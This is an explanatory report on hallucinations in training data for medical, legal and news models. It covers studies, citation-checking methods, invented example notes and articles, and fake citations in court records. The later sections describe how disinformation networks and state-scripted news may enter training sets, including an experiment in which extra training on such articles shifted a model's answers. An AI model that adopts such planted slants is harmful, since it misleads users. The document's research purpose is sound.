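*Med-HEAL* (Liao, Franco and colleagues, 2026) collects wrong answers that BioMistral-7B, a small medical model, gave to 962 questions about real discharge summaries. In one example, the doctors first suspected pneumonia but later confirmed heart failure, and the model gave pneumonia as the final diagnosis. In another, it reported a procedure from the patient's first hospital stay as part of the second. Its accuracy was 74.1% when the question came with one summary, 62.3% with two and 38.9% with three. The team chose BioMistral because it was prone to hallucinate, so a current generator should do much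 better. Even so, answers that draw on several notes deserve more checking than those that draw on one.

The evidence doesn't support choosing a medical model as the generator by default. *Medical Hallucinations in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) compared seven general models with four medical ones. The median share of answers free of hallucinations was 76.6% for the general models and 51.3% for the medical ones. MedGemma, a medical model from Google, scored between 28.6% and 61.9%. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general model, scored 87.6%, and more than 97% when prompted to reason step by step.

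Kim and colleagues conclude that safety comes more from the broad knowledge and reasoning of large models than from narrow medical training. Their comparison can't quite establish this, because the medical models included several small, older ones built on Llama. The test also included tasks such as recalling a paper's title from its index number, which has little to do with treating patients. A fairer comparison would test one model before and after medical training.

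Woo, Burkhart and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic data distillation enables the extraction of clinical information at scale*, trained a small model for a single task, extracting information from clinical notes. They had Llama 3.1 70B write questions and answers about real discharge summaries, then used them to fine-tune the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. On 23 questions about each of 100 real notes, the small model's average accuracy, weighted to count each type of answer equally, rose from 84% to 93.5%. Llama 3.1 70B scored 88.7%.

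The large model's most instructive mistake involved information missing from the note. When a question such as "Does the patient have a history of diabetes?" was paired with a discharge summary that didn't mention diabetes, the model sometimes answered no and sometimes answered that the note didn't contain enough information. A model trained on the "no" answers learns to treat unrecorded conditions as absent.

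Woo and colleagues resolved the ambiguity by rewording the question to ask whether the note contained a history of the condition. If the note doesn't mention the condition, "No" is then correct, and a clinician can decide separately what the omission means. A discharge summary would probably mention an amputated leg but could easily leave out childhood asthma. The paper gives no measurement of how much the rewording helped.

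It does show how much a model needs training examples with questions whose answers are not in the note. The table gives the share of yes-or-no questions that each of three versions of the small model handled correctly.

| Version of Llama 3.1 8B | Answer in the note | Answer not in the note |
|---|---|---|
| Before this fine-tuning | 87% | 28% |
| Fine-tuned on answerable questions only | 88% | 0% |
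| Fine-tuned on answerable and unanswerable questions | 88% | 80% |

Training only on answerable questions removed what little ability the model had to recognise a missing answer. Adding unanswerable questions fixed this without making its other answers worse. The unanswerable questions need to be varied, though. Of the 42,498 test questions the large model wrote, 997 were about body mass index, and nearly all of those were unanswerable. A model trained on similar questions could learn to reply "not available" whenever a question mentions body mass index, without reading the note.

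The large model also had trouble interpreting numbers. It reduced a range of 60–70% to one of its limits, and it classified a woman's haemoglobin as low because it used the normal range for men. Woo and colleagues got better results by asking the model for the number alone and having a program apply the threshold. For creatinine, a measure of kidney function, the large model's accuracy rose from 83% to 89%, even though the program used one threshold for both sexes.

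A program or a reworded question won't fix every error. Doctors who examined the errors that remained in the tests by Kim and colleagues traced 64–72% to faulty reasoning about causes or time rather than missing knowledge. Looking up each fact would probably leave many such errors in place.

### Why a 99% hallucination rate can be harmless

Some synthetic medical data comes as tables, with one row per patient and columns for details such as age and diagnosis. In *Magnitude and Impact of Hallucinations in Tabular Synthetic Health Data*, Pilgram and colleagues (2025) trained seven kinds of generator on samples from 12 real health data sets. The generators were statistical and neural-network programs for tables, not language models. The team counted a synthetic row as a hallucination if it didn't exactly match anyone in the full data set. The median hallucination rate was 99.1%.

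The figure is less alarming than it sounds because it follows largely from the definition. A table with 20 columns and five possible values in each allows about 95 trillion different rows, while the largest data set in the study covered about four million people. Most possible rows therefore describe no real person, and a generator's new rows will seldom match a real person exactly. The definition treats a woman with prostate cancer as the same kind of error as an ordinary combination of age, diagnosis and postcode that nobody happens to have.

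Pilgram and colleagues then trained models on the synthetic rows to predict outcomes for real patients. They measured accuracy by AUC, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. For most generators, the hallucination rate had no detectable effect on AUC. In the worst case, AUC fell by 0.0002 for each percentage point increase in the rate, or by 0.02 as the rate went from 0% to 100%. This analysis covered only about a fifth of the trained generators, because the rate varied too little in the others.

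The synthetic rows weren't as good as real ones, however. On hospital data from California, one type of prediction model had a typical AUC of 0.81 when trained on real data and 0.67 when trained on synthetic data. The synthetic data evidently had faults that the hallucination rate didn't measure.

The rates in these studies can't be ranked, because each one counts something different.

| Study | What it counts | Counts as a hallucination if | Rate |
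|---|---|---|---|
| Asgari and colleagues | Sentences in a note | The transcript doesn't support the sentence | 1.47% |
| Kim and colleagues | Answers to test questions | The answer is wrong, illogical or lacks clinical evidence | Median 23.4% for general models, 48.7% for medical ones |
| Pilgram and colleagues | Rows in a table | Nobody in the population has the same values | Median 99.1% |

Under the table definition, the rate for the NHS England team's patients would be close to 100%, because the team deliberately invented them all. A generator that copied real patients would score 0%, but the copying would be a serious breach of privacy. A lower rate is always better in notes and answers, but in tables a very low rate can be a sign that the generator has copied real patients.

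The reassuring result about prediction doesn't apply to text either. A prediction model learns overall patterns from thousands of rows, so one odd patient record hardly affects it, but a language model can learn a wrong dose as a fact and repeat it to someone who takes the drug.

### Four faults in one note

The following example is invented. The generator receives an event from a patient's journey and writes a note about it.

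- **Journey:** "3 March 2026. Man, 72, had a TIA in 2021. Arrives dizzy, with palpitations. ECG shows atrial fibrillation. Team starts bisoprolol and treatment to prevent stroke."
- **Note:** "3 March 2026. 72-year-old man with palpitations. ECG: atrial fibrillation. No previous stroke or TIA. Started bisoprolol 250 mg once daily. Dizzy after first dose. Aspirin 75 mg once daily to prevent stroke."

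Atrial fibrillation is an irregular heartbeat that raises the risk of stroke, a TIA is a brief stroke-like attack, and bisoprolol slows the heart.

| Fault | What it can slip past | What catches it |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible dose: bisoprolol 250 mg | Comparison with the journey, which gives no dose | A range check against a drug reference, where the usual maximum is 20 mg a day |
| Wrong sequence: dizzy after the first dose | A timestamp test, or a claim checker that sees only "he was dizzy" | Comparing the order of events with the journey |
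| False negative: no previous stroke or TIA | Checks on doses and dates | Comparison with the patient's history |
| Outdated guideline: aspirin to prevent stroke | Comparison with the journey, and the dose check | Looking up the guideline in force on the date of the note |

The range check is easy to run but crude. It would pass a dose of 10 mg for a frail patient who should start on 1.25 mg, and it doesn't test whether bisoprolol is the right drug.

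A model that trains on many notes with the wrong sequence could learn to blame drugs for symptoms that came before them.

The aspirin is the hardest fault to find, because the dose is normal and the purpose matches the journey. In 2014 NICE, England's guideline body, advised against aspirin alone for preventing stroke in atrial fibrillation. It had been an accepted option for some patients, so plenty of older text recommends it, and a validator working from memory might approve it. The check has to use the note's date, because the same line could be correct in a record from 2010.

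The builder should correct the history before the treatment, because the choice of stroke prevention depends on the patient's risk of stroke, and a previous TIA raises that risk considerably. A validator that corrected the aspirin line while the note still recorded no previous TIA could choose a treatment plan suited to a lower-risk patient.

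## Legal data: citations, holdings and jurisdictions

Training data can safely include invented patients, but any court ruling it cites must be real, correctly described and applied in the right jurisdiction. Builders of legal datasets therefore spend much of their checking effort on citations.

### How builders make legal fine-tuning sets

*Large Language Models Meet Legal Artificial Intelligence* (Hou, Ye and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 16 families of legal models and found that general models such as ChatGPT and GPT-4 generated most of the fine-tuning data. They generated it from older legal data sets, court documents, exam questions, and websites where people ask for legal advice.

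Lawyer LLaMA and DISC-LawLLM, both Chinese models, are typical. The training data for Lawyer LLaMA started from JEC-QA, a set of about 26,000 legal exam questions. The data for DISC-LawLLM started from the same questions and five other data sets, including one for predicting judgments and two for extracting information from legal documents. Both teams also gave the generator reference statutes, partly to reduce hallucination. The survey doesn't report how much this form of grounded generation helped.

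A supplied copy of a statute may be out of date, and it doesn't show how courts have interpreted the statute. The missing interpretations matter more in the United States, where courts must follow certain earlier decisions, than in China, where statutes are the main source of law.

A judgment contains the parties' arguments as well as the court's findings, and dataset builders often use programs that look for standard phrases to find where each part begins. Hou and colleagues found errors in these phrases in about 10% of the case documents they analysed. A program that splits a judgment in the wrong place could present a losing argument as the court's decision.

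### How often models invent cases

The best-known hallucination rates come from Stanford researchers and are now old. In a 2024 study of questions about federal court cases, rates ranged from 58% for GPT-4 to 88% for Llama 2, according to *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026). Commercial research tools that search a legal database before answering hallucinated less often, at a rate of 17% to 33%, according to a 2025 article cited in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026).

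For *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) gave 92 legal drafting prompts to eight ChatGPT models and checked more than 8,000 citations. They counted a citation as hallucinated if the case didn't exist or if the name belonged to a different case. The rate was around 25% for early GPT-3.5 models and 1.23% for the best GPT-4o model of mid-2024, but 6.57% for GPT-5.1, released in late 2025. These rates are lower than Stanford's partly because the team didn't count misdescriptions of real cases.

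Nobody has fully explained the rise. Newer models cite more cases per document than GPT-3.5 did, and less famous ones, which should be harder to recall. But the GPT-4o models cited the most obscure cases, and one of them had the lowest error rate, so obscurity can't be the whole reason. The team based its prompts on real filings that contained invented citations, so the rates may also be higher than for ordinary legal writing. A builder using a 2026 model will have to measure its rate directly.

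### Six checks on one citation

Liu and colleagues also planted errors in real court briefs to test whether models could find them. One of their altered passages makes roughly this claim:

> Members of the US Parole Commission count as "persons" under section 1983 when they apply the Eighth Amendment's ban on cruel and unusual punishment. *Fletcher v. District of Columbia*, 370 F.3d 1223, 1224 (D.C. Cir. 2004).

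Section 1983 is a federal law that lets people sue officials who violate their rights while acting under state or District of Columbia law. The passage contains two planted errors and also omits a note about the case's later history, as a generator easily might. The six checks are ordered roughly from easiest to hardest.

1. Does the case exist? The citation refers to page 1223 of volume 370 of the *Federal Reporter*, third series. A database look-up finds a case there.
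2. Do the name, court, date and reporter match? They do. In the ChatGPT test, by contrast, a citation to *In re Grand Jury Subpoenas* led to a real page that belongs to *Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co.*
3. Is the quotation there, on the page given? This passage quotes nothing, but its page number is wrong. The team replaced the correct page with an earlier one, 1224.
4. Does the case support the proposition? It doesn't. The original brief said that section 1983 covers the commissioners when they act under the D.C. Revitalization Act, which gave them power over the District's parolees. The altered version names a real amendment and sounds plausible, so a checker has to read the opinion to find the mistake.
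5. Is the case still good law? The court vacated its judgment after a rehearing later in 2004, on other grounds. A vacated judgment doesn't bind later courts, although a lawyer may still cite its reasoning and disclose what happened. The original brief did disclose it.
6. Does the case apply in this jurisdiction? Even before the rehearing, the ruling bound the federal trial court in Washington but not a court in Florida. It also concerned parolees from the District. The Commission acts under federal law when it handles an ordinary federal prisoner, so the same rule might not apply.

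The last answer depends on both the case and the question in the training example. A builder can make this check much easier by recording a jurisdiction and a date for every example. Statutes need the same six checks, with the section number replacing the reporter and the dates in force replacing the later history.

### What a database look-up can settle

Looking up the citation in a database settles the first check, and also the second if the database returns the case's name, court and date. CourtListener, a free database of American court records, can match a citation against more than 18 million others. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, warns that CourtListener's look-up tool can't establish whether a case supports the point it is cited for. To find out whether a later court has overturned the case, a builder needs a citator, a database that tracks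 how later decisions treated earlier ones. The established citators require paid subscriptions. Free Law Project, the non-profit that runs CourtListener, was still testing a free one in November 2026.

A failed look-up doesn't prove that a case is invented. Liu and colleagues extracted 27,949 citations from federal appeal briefs filed between 2012 and 2021, and 2,854 of them, about 10%, weren't in the CourtListener database. Lawyers filed these briefs before ChatGPT existed, so nearly all of the missing cases are probably real. Most of the citations used numbers from Westlaw or Lexis, the two main commercial databases.

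Suppose a generator writes 1,000 citations and invents 6.57% of them, as GPT-5.1 did. If it cites hard-to-find cases as often as those lawyers did, then:

invented citations ≈ 66

real citations not found = 934 × 0.102 ≈ 95

share of failed look-ups that are false alarms = 95 ÷ (95 + 66) ≈ 59%

At the best GPT-4o model's rate of 1.23%, the share rises to 89%. A failed look-up is therefore weaker evidence that the citation was invented when the generator is more accurate. Deleting every citation that fails the look-up would also make the data set less varied, since many cases with only a Westlaw or Lexis number are unpublished rulings on narrow points.

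The remedy is to search a second source before deleting anything. The benchmark's test set included 132 correct citations that CourtListener couldn't find. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 66% of them as false, while GPT-5 flagged only 25% because it often found the case elsewhere. The problem is smaller in Canada because CanLII, a free national database, has nearly complete coverage of cases decided after 2001, so a failed look-up for a recent Canadian case is strong evidence that the case is invented.

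### How well models do the harder checks

LePhantomCite, a benchmark by Liu and colleagues, contains 1,300 passages. A thousand come from real briefs, and half of those have planted errors. Older models wrote the other 300, which state what a case decided. A checker has to extract the citations, look them up and mark the faulty text.

On the 390 test passages, GPT-5 found 58% of the errors without tools and 84% when it could search the web and CourtListener. Only 41% of its flags were correct, even though the set had far more errors than most builders would face. Claude Opus 4.8, running in Anthropic's Claude Code software, had the best F1 score, 68.8%. It found 63% of the errors, fewer than GPT-5 with search, but 76% of its flags were correct.

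The table shows how GPT-5 did on each kind of error when it had the search tools.

| Error | Share found by GPT-5 |
|---|---|
| Case doesn't exist | Over 80% |
| Name and reporter belong to different cases | Over 80% |
| Wrong page | 53% |
| Altered quotation | 95% |
| Misstated holding | 83% |
| Case no longer good law | Not tested |
| Wrong jurisdiction | Not tested |

The score for wrong pages is low largely because of gaps in the source data. Many free copies of opinions lack the official page numbers, and about a fifth of the opinions the models retrieved had no page numbers or no usable text. A builder who doesn't need page references could remove them from the training examples.

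The score for misstated holdings may be too high. Of the 416 such errors in the benchmark, 258 came from the older models, which had generated holdings from only the citation and year. A wholly wrong holding should be easier to spot than a small change to a correct one.

Those 300 statements also show that consistency checks can pass false answers. The data set's original creators asked each model twice and counted an answer as free of hallucination if the two responses agreed. Of the 300 answers, 115 passed. When Liu and colleagues looked up the cases in Westlaw, they could confirm only 42 of the 300, so at least 73 of the 115 consistent answers were wrong. Current models would probably do better, but a builder still shouldn't accept a holding just because the generator repeats it.

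Checkers do much better when they don't have to find the case themselves. *When Citations Mislead?* (Demir and Canbaz, 2026) tested seven models on 3,396 claims about 85 decisions by New York's highest court. For each claim, the models received the full decision and judged whether it supported the claim, contradicted it or didn't address it. Gemini 3 Flash was right 97% of the time. It accepted only 3.5% of the faulty claims and rejected almost none of the good ones.

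Gemini may have had an advantage, because the team also used it to extract the real claims that served as examples for the synthetic ones. But Kimi K2 Thinking, from another developer, scored 95%. The two benchmarks differ in their tasks, errors and models, so the gap between their scores has several causes. Even so, a builder who stores the full opinion with each example can give a checker the easier task.

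On average, the models accepted 15.4% of claims that went beyond the decision, but only 4.3% of claims that contradicted it. They did worst on claims that mentioned a relevant precedent the decision never cited. Llama 3.3 70B judged only 24% of these correctly, compared with 95% for Gemini 3 Flash.

Models also had some difficulty telling the majority's view from a dissent, averaging 86% accuracy on claims that swapped the two. This error is serious in training data because a dissenting judge disagrees with the result, so a model that learns the dissent as the holding may learn the opposite of the law.

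Some of the other mistakes are less worrying. One decision referred to a traffic offence only by its section number, and a claim about the decision called it leaving the scene of an accident. Most of the models marked the claim as supported. Demir and Canbaz count this as an error because the description, though correct, isn't in the decision. A builder could keep such a claim after checking the statute.

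Using several checkers should help, since only eight of the 3,396 claims fooled all seven models. But neither benchmark tests whether a checker can recognise an overturned case or one from the wrong jurisdiction. A builder still needs a citator and probably a lawyer for those two checks.

### False authorities in court records

Court records now contain a growing number of invented citations. Legal researcher Damien Charlotin's database of decisions about such material listed 2,334 cases when Robert (2026) reported on it on 23 November in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*. The quarterly count fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 376 in the third, which Charlotin attributes largely to better models. Still, the year's total of 1,390 exceeds that of all earlier years combined. *AI Hallucination Cases* generally includes a case only if a court found or implied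 that someone had relied on hallucinated material, so the database omits errors that nobody noticed.

Most of these decisions mention a false citation in order to reject it. A careful lawyer would not be misled, but a language model trained on them might be. *Negation Neglect* found that a model can learn a claim as true from documents that repeatedly call it false.

*Mata v. Avianca* (2023), the first prominent case, shows how easily a warning can get lost. A New York judge penalised two lawyers for citing cases that ChatGPT had invented, and attached one of the fakes, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, to the ruling with a watermark to warn readers not to cite it. According to UNC Law Library, Westlaw and Lexis both initially copied the full text of the fake case into their databases and added links to the other fake cases it cited. Within days they replaced the text with an image.

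Westlaw and Lexis now put a notice on decisions that discuss suspect citations. By early June 2026, Westlaw had labelled 797 decisions and Lexis 889. The publishers add these notices themselves, so a copy from a free source may not have one.

Rulings in which the court itself relied on a false authority are more dangerous, because nothing in the text marks the citation as false. There are at least three American examples:

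- In a Georgia divorce case, a trial judge denied a woman's petition in an order that relied on nonexistent cases. Watkins (2025), in *Shahid v. Esaam*, vacated the order for the state's Court of Appeals. The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), a legal blog, notes that a lawyer had apparently drafted the order for the judge, a common practice in state courts.
- In a Georgia murder case, a trial court denied a new trial after using a prosecutor's brief that cited nonexistent cases. The state's Supreme Court vacated that order too, as Bloomberg Government's *Georgia Prosecutor Punished for AI Errors in Murder Case Briefs* (2026) reports.
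- In Mississippi, a federal judge issued an order in July 2025 that named people who weren't parties to the case and attributed phrases to a state law that don't appear in it. The judge later said that a clerk had used the AI tool Perplexity on an early draft. Robinson (2026), in *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge’s orders cite fabricated parties*, reports that even the corrected order cited a case that doesn't exist. In October 2026 an appeals court vacated a later injunction in the case and assigned it to another judge.

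These texts have an obvious route into training data. *Towards Best Practices for Open Datasets for LLM Training* (2025) includes CourtListener's opinions, which anyone can download in bulk, among its open data sets. But no study appears to have traced any of the false citations into a training set, or shown that a model learned one from a court record.

The effect on a large model is probably small so far. Most invented cases appear in only one or two decisions, and scattered errors seem to do much less damage than repeated ones. *Varghese* may be an exception because many articles have discussed it, although only one other court had cited it by June 2026. The risk is greater for a model fine-tuned on a small dataset, where many examples may come from a single faulty ruling.

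A builder can reduce that risk by comparing the source rulings with Charlotin's list and running the six checks on the rulings' citations. Recording when each ruling was downloaded is also important. In the Mississippi case, the court replaced its first order on the docket with a corrected version with the same date, 20 July 2025. Two data sets could therefore contain different versions of the order under the same case number and date, and both versions would cite the nonexistent case.

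## News data: quotations, attributions and dates

A builder can look up a court ruling by its citation, but no database records everything people have said in public. To check a quotation, a builder usually has to find a recording or transcript.

Builders use synthetic news to train several kinds of model. Summarisation and headline models learn from articles paired with a shorter text. Fact-checking models learn from claims paired with evidence and a verdict, and false-news detectors learn from a mixture of true and false articles. These last two kinds of model need false examples, so builders use generators to write some of them.

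### How deliberate falsehoods lose their labels

Suppose a builder generates 5,000 false articles for a detector and stores the label "false" in a separate column. Someone collecting news text for pre-training may copy only the article column. Labels can also flip when someone merges two data sets, if 1 means "false" in one and "true" in the other. Either way, a model trains on the false articles as ordinary news.

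Some existing test sets would be easy to misuse like this. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, had people mark the unsupported parts of news summaries, most of them written by models. In one summary, "UKIP leader Nigel Goldsmith", who never existed, wins an election for mayor of London. *Thomson* (2026), a report on continual training of large models, describes a test of 1,250 items built from this collection. Each item has an article, a summary and the question of whether the article supports the summary. Without the yes-or-no answer, an item looks exactly like a training pair for a summariser.

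A label written into a false article would survive copying, but *Negation Neglect* found that models can learn a claim despite repeated warnings that it is false. It is safer to store false articles separately and write them about invented people and places. A detector might then learn to treat invented names as a sign of falsehood, so the true examples need invented names too. In fine-tuning, the builder can also compute the loss on the verdict alone, so that the model receives the false article as input but is not trained to generate it.

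### When journalists' summaries were unsupported too

The best-known example of faulty news training data is human-written. XSum, a data set for training summarisers, pairs 226,711 BBC articles with one-sentence summaries by the same journalists. Maynez and colleagues had three annotators check each of 500 pairs. In 76.9% of these pairs, all three agreed that at least one word in the summary had no support in the article.

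This happened because the data set's builders took each article's opening sentence as its "summary" and removed it from the article. Journalists often put a full name or a year in the opening sentence and don't repeat it. For one article, only the summary gave the year of the London mayoral election, 2016. The added details were probably true, but Maynez and colleagues presumed this without checking.

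A summariser trained on such pairs learns to add details that aren't in its source, but it doesn't have the journalist's knowledge of the story. The best of the four systems in the study put unsupported material in 73.1% of its summaries. The annotators unanimously judged only about one in nine of those summaries to be true. The data set wasn't the only cause of errors, since the systems also misrepresented information that was in the article in 17–20% of summaries, compared with 7.4% for the journalists.

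Faulty reference summaries also distort testing. The usual score measures how many words a model's summary shares with the reference. *FactPEGASUS* (2022) points out that a model that leaves out an unsupported detail in the reference therefore scores lower than one that repeats it.

The systems in these studies are long obsolete, but anyone who makes summary pairs by cutting the first sentence from each article will recreate the problem. The simplest fix is to put that sentence back in the article.

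### How much published news models write

A builder who collects news articles as source text may also be collecting model output. In *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025), Russell, Karpinska and colleagues ran the AI detector Pangram on 186,507 articles that 1,528 American newspapers published online in summer 2025. Pangram marked 5.2% as AI-generated and another 3.9% as a mixture of human and AI writing. The combined share was 1.7% at papers with a circulation above 100,000 and 9.3% at smaller ones. By language, the combined share was 8% for articles in English and 31% for those in other languages, mostly Spanish.

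Two of the authors also wrote Pangram's technical report, but independent evidence supports the result. Pangram flagged AI use in only five of 5,029 opinion articles that three national papers published before ChatGPT's release. In a sample, a rival detector, GPTZero, agreed with 98% of Pangram's "human" labels and 78% of its "AI" labels.

The team then checked 100 articles of each kind by hand. It found at least one hallucinated claim in 41 of the AI-generated articles and five of the human-written ones. AI may not explain the whole difference, since small newspapers with few editors could both use more AI and check their articles less.

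Removing AI-generated articles would help a builder less than the 41% suggests. In 10,000 articles with the rates above:

faulty AI-generated articles ≈ 524 × 0.41 ≈ 215

faulty human-written articles ≈ 9,085 × 0.05 ≈ 454

Discarding the AI-generated articles would remove 5% of the data and about a third of the faulty articles. The estimate of a third is rough because it rests on five faulty human-written articles and leaves out the mixed ones, which the team didn't check.

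Builders can't rely on newspapers to disclose which articles a model wrote. Only seven of 200 sampled articles that Pangram had flagged for AI use disclosed it. An EU transparency rule for AI-generated text on matters of public interest took effect on 2 August 2026 (Media and Journalism Research Center, *AI Transparency in European News Media*, 2026). It exempts text that a person has reviewed and for which someone holds editorial responsibility, so much model-written news can still appear without a label.

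### Five faults in one article

In this invented example, a generator receives notes from the transcript of a council meeting and writes a news article.

- **Transcript, 3 March 2026:** Councillor Reyes says, "I can't support closing the library on Saturdays until we've seen the figures." Cole, the finance director, says that closing would save about $40,000 a year. A resident calls the plan "an attack on working families". The council postpones its vote.
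- **Article, 4 March 2026:** "Councillor Reyes told Tuesday's meeting, 'I will never support closing the library.' Reyes said that closing on Saturdays would save $40,000 a year. The plan, an attack on working families, follows last month's flood at the library, which opened in 1911."

**The quotation is altered.** A program can catch this by searching the transcript for the exact words in quotation marks. A similarity score would work poorly, because the real and altered sentences share most of their words. Russell and colleagues found the same fault in a real article about a board of commissioners meeting. Most of its quotations resembled things people had said, but the wording wasn't in the transcript.

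A quotation can match the transcript exactly and still mislead. "I can't support closing the library on Saturdays" matches but omits the condition that follows, so a checker should also see the surrounding sentences. If the transcript is in doubt, the quotation should be checked against the recording. The builder needs to keep the original words of a translated quotation.

The $40,000 saving is attributed to the wrong speaker. The figure is in the transcript, so a checker that looks only for the number will miss the error. The check has to match each statement with the person who made it. If the source is another news report, the builder should trace the statement back to the report where it first appeared.

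Tracing a claim to its source can also show what kind of source it is. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, describes an answer from Google's Gemini about whether Elon Musk gave a Nazi salute. Gemini presented lines from a satirical radio programme as fact. It credited another claim to Wikipedia, which attributed the claim to "some media outlets" and cited a paywalled newspaper article.

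**The article states an opinion as fact.** The phrase "an attack on working families" is also in the transcript, so a search would find it, but the article doesn't attribute it to the resident who said it. For any statement that contains a judgement, the checker should ask whose judgement it is and whether the text says so. Choosing whose opinions to include can also give a data set a political slant, which a bias audit has to measure across many articles.

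**An old event appears as new.** If the library flooded in June 2023, a generator that reproduces details from an article published that summer may report the flood as current. To find such errors, the builder can replace words such as "last month", "current" and "former" with dates and names, then check each one. One newspaper article in the audit by Russell and colleagues referred to "former President Trump" in 2025, when he was in office. Another gave 2030 as the expiry date of a programme that ends in 2027.

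A date can also make an outdated statement safe to keep. Radiodays Europe reports that an AI assistant named Francis as pope in May 2025, after Leo XIV succeeded him. The same answer would be correct in a training example dated March 2025. Developing stories need particular care because early figures, such as death tolls, often change. In the EBU study, 47% of answers about deaths in the Myanmar earthquake had a significant fault other than sourcing, compared with 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup.

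**The background is invented.** The transcript doesn't give the year the library opened. If the article is meant to follow its source, the builder should delete the year. To keep it, the builder should find two independent sources that agree on it.

The repaired article might read: "On 3 March 2026, Councillor Reyes said, 'I can't support closing the library on Saturdays until we've seen the figures.' Cole, the finance director, said that closing would save about $40,000 a year. One resident called the plan 'an attack on working families'." Every statement now passes, but the article still doesn't mention that the council postponed its vote, and only a separate check for omissions would catch that.

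### Why copied reports are not independent

Suppose a dataset builder finds the year 1911 on two websites, and each site gets such dates wrong 5% of the time. If their errors are independent, the chance that both are wrong is 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%. If one site copied the date from the other, the chance is still 5%, because the second site adds no new evidence.

News organisations constantly copy one another, usually legitimately. Russell and colleagues found 16,580 articles that were identical or very similar to others in their collection, forming 6,413 groups. The Associated Press, a news agency that supplies stories to many papers, appeared in 1,664 of those groups. A program that counts web addresses would treat an agency story in 40 papers as 40 sources.

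Reworded copies are harder to recognise, and models may be making them more common. Pangram marked 14.3% of the reworded copies as AI-generated, compared with 3.1% of the near-exact ones.

A website's name may be a poor guide to where its text came from. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open training set, for text that matched news the Chinese state had scripted or selected. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so blocking those sites would have left the other 88% in the data.

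To judge whether reports are independent, the builder needs to know what each one relies on. Two reports that name different witnesses or documents are probably independent. A shared mistake or an unusual shared phrase suggests a common origin. Two reporters at the same press conference can independently confirm what the speaker said, but not whether it was true.

A program can group similar articles and count each group as one source. A person can then examine the claims that depend on a single group. Many true local stories will have only one source. Deleting them all would leave mostly national news in the data set, so it is better to keep the important ones and name the source in the text.

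### Faulty answers are not proof of faulty training data

The EBU study is the largest recent test of how AI assistants handle news. In May and June 2025, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Journalists assessed 2,709 answers and found at least one significant fault in 45% of them. Significant sourcing faults appeared in 31% of all answers, and significant inaccuracies in 20%. Gemini did much worse than the others, with significant faults in 76% of its answers, mainly because of its sourcing.

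In the BBC's own assessments, the share of assistants' answers with a significant fault fell from 51% in an earlier test to 37%. Current rates could be much lower, since the tested models are now more than a year old. EBU (2025) said that it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis, but it was still citing the 2025 results in July 2026, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026).

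The 45% figure doesn't measure errors in training data, because the study assessed only the finished answers. An answer can be faulty because the assistant retrieved a bad page, misread a good one, linked to the wrong page or recalled something false from training. Gemini's sourcing faults probably came more from how it found and linked pages than from what it had learned. The assistants were also asked to use the broadcasters' own reporting where possible, which may have made sourcing harder than in ordinary use.

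In December 2024, an AI-generated Apple notification under the BBC's name falsely said that Luigi Mangione, accused of murdering an insurance executive, had shot himself. Apple has said that it trains its models on human-annotated and synthetic data. Here too, no published evidence connects the error with any training example, and a model can garble a headline without having learned from a bad one.

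XSum is a clearer case, because Maynez and colleagues examined both the training pairs and the output of models trained on them. But they didn't retrain the same models on repaired pairs, so their study can't show how many of the models' errors came from the data.

### Networks of false-news sites

Some sites publish so many falsehoods that they could affect models as well as readers. The most discussed are the roughly 150 sites of the Pravda network. According to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025), they only republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, estimated that the network published 3.6 million articles in 2024. According to the AI Incident Database, NewsGuard said these articles were now part of the output of Western AI systems.

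Accounts of the network often confuse training with search. Meduza (2025) reported in its headline that the network had flooded training data, but the NewsGuard statement it quoted was about "retrieved data", meaning pages a chatbot finds when it searches. The American Sunlight Project, a non-profit, did warn about training data, but described the problem only as likely.

In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov and Makhortykh (2025) found a much smaller effect on chatbots. They tested four chatbots with 13 prompts about Kremlin-linked claims. Only 5% of the answers repeated disinformation and 8% referred to Kremlin-linked disinformation sites, according to the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025). Alyukov and Makhortykh think such references can result from "data voids", subjects on which credible sources have published little, rather than from successful manipulation.

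Riddle notes that the researchers published their method in detail, while NewsGuard has not fully disclosed its own. But thirteen prompts is a small sample, and the result depends heavily on which claims they choose. The network could have little effect on most questions and still dominate the answers to a few obscure ones.

*We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) reports that, in a later test, popular chatbots mostly debunked false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. They did better than search engines, while the AI summaries above search results did worse.

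None of these tests examined training data. There appears to be no published count of the Pravda network's pages in a training set, and no experiment showing that a model learned a particular falsehood from them. Repeating the questions with search turned off would help, because a false claim that persists must come from the model itself, although the model could have learned it from another site.

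The closest evidence concerns state media, whose articles may be true but one-sided. Waight and colleagues matched 3.1 million documents, or 1.64% of the Chinese text in CulturaX, to state-coordinated news. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share reached 24%. Commercial models could complete 3% to almost 10% of distinctive phrases from this news, which suggests that they had trained on it. Messing, a co-author, later found substantially higher rates in newer models.

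The team also tested the effect of such text by training Llama 2 13B, an older open model, on 6,400 additional state-scripted articles. When asked about China's government in Chinese, the retrained model gave a more favourable answer than the original almost 80% of the time. Other Chinese text had a similar but weaker effect. The experiment shows that news in a training set can change a model's answers, but it measured how favourable the answers were, not whether they were true.

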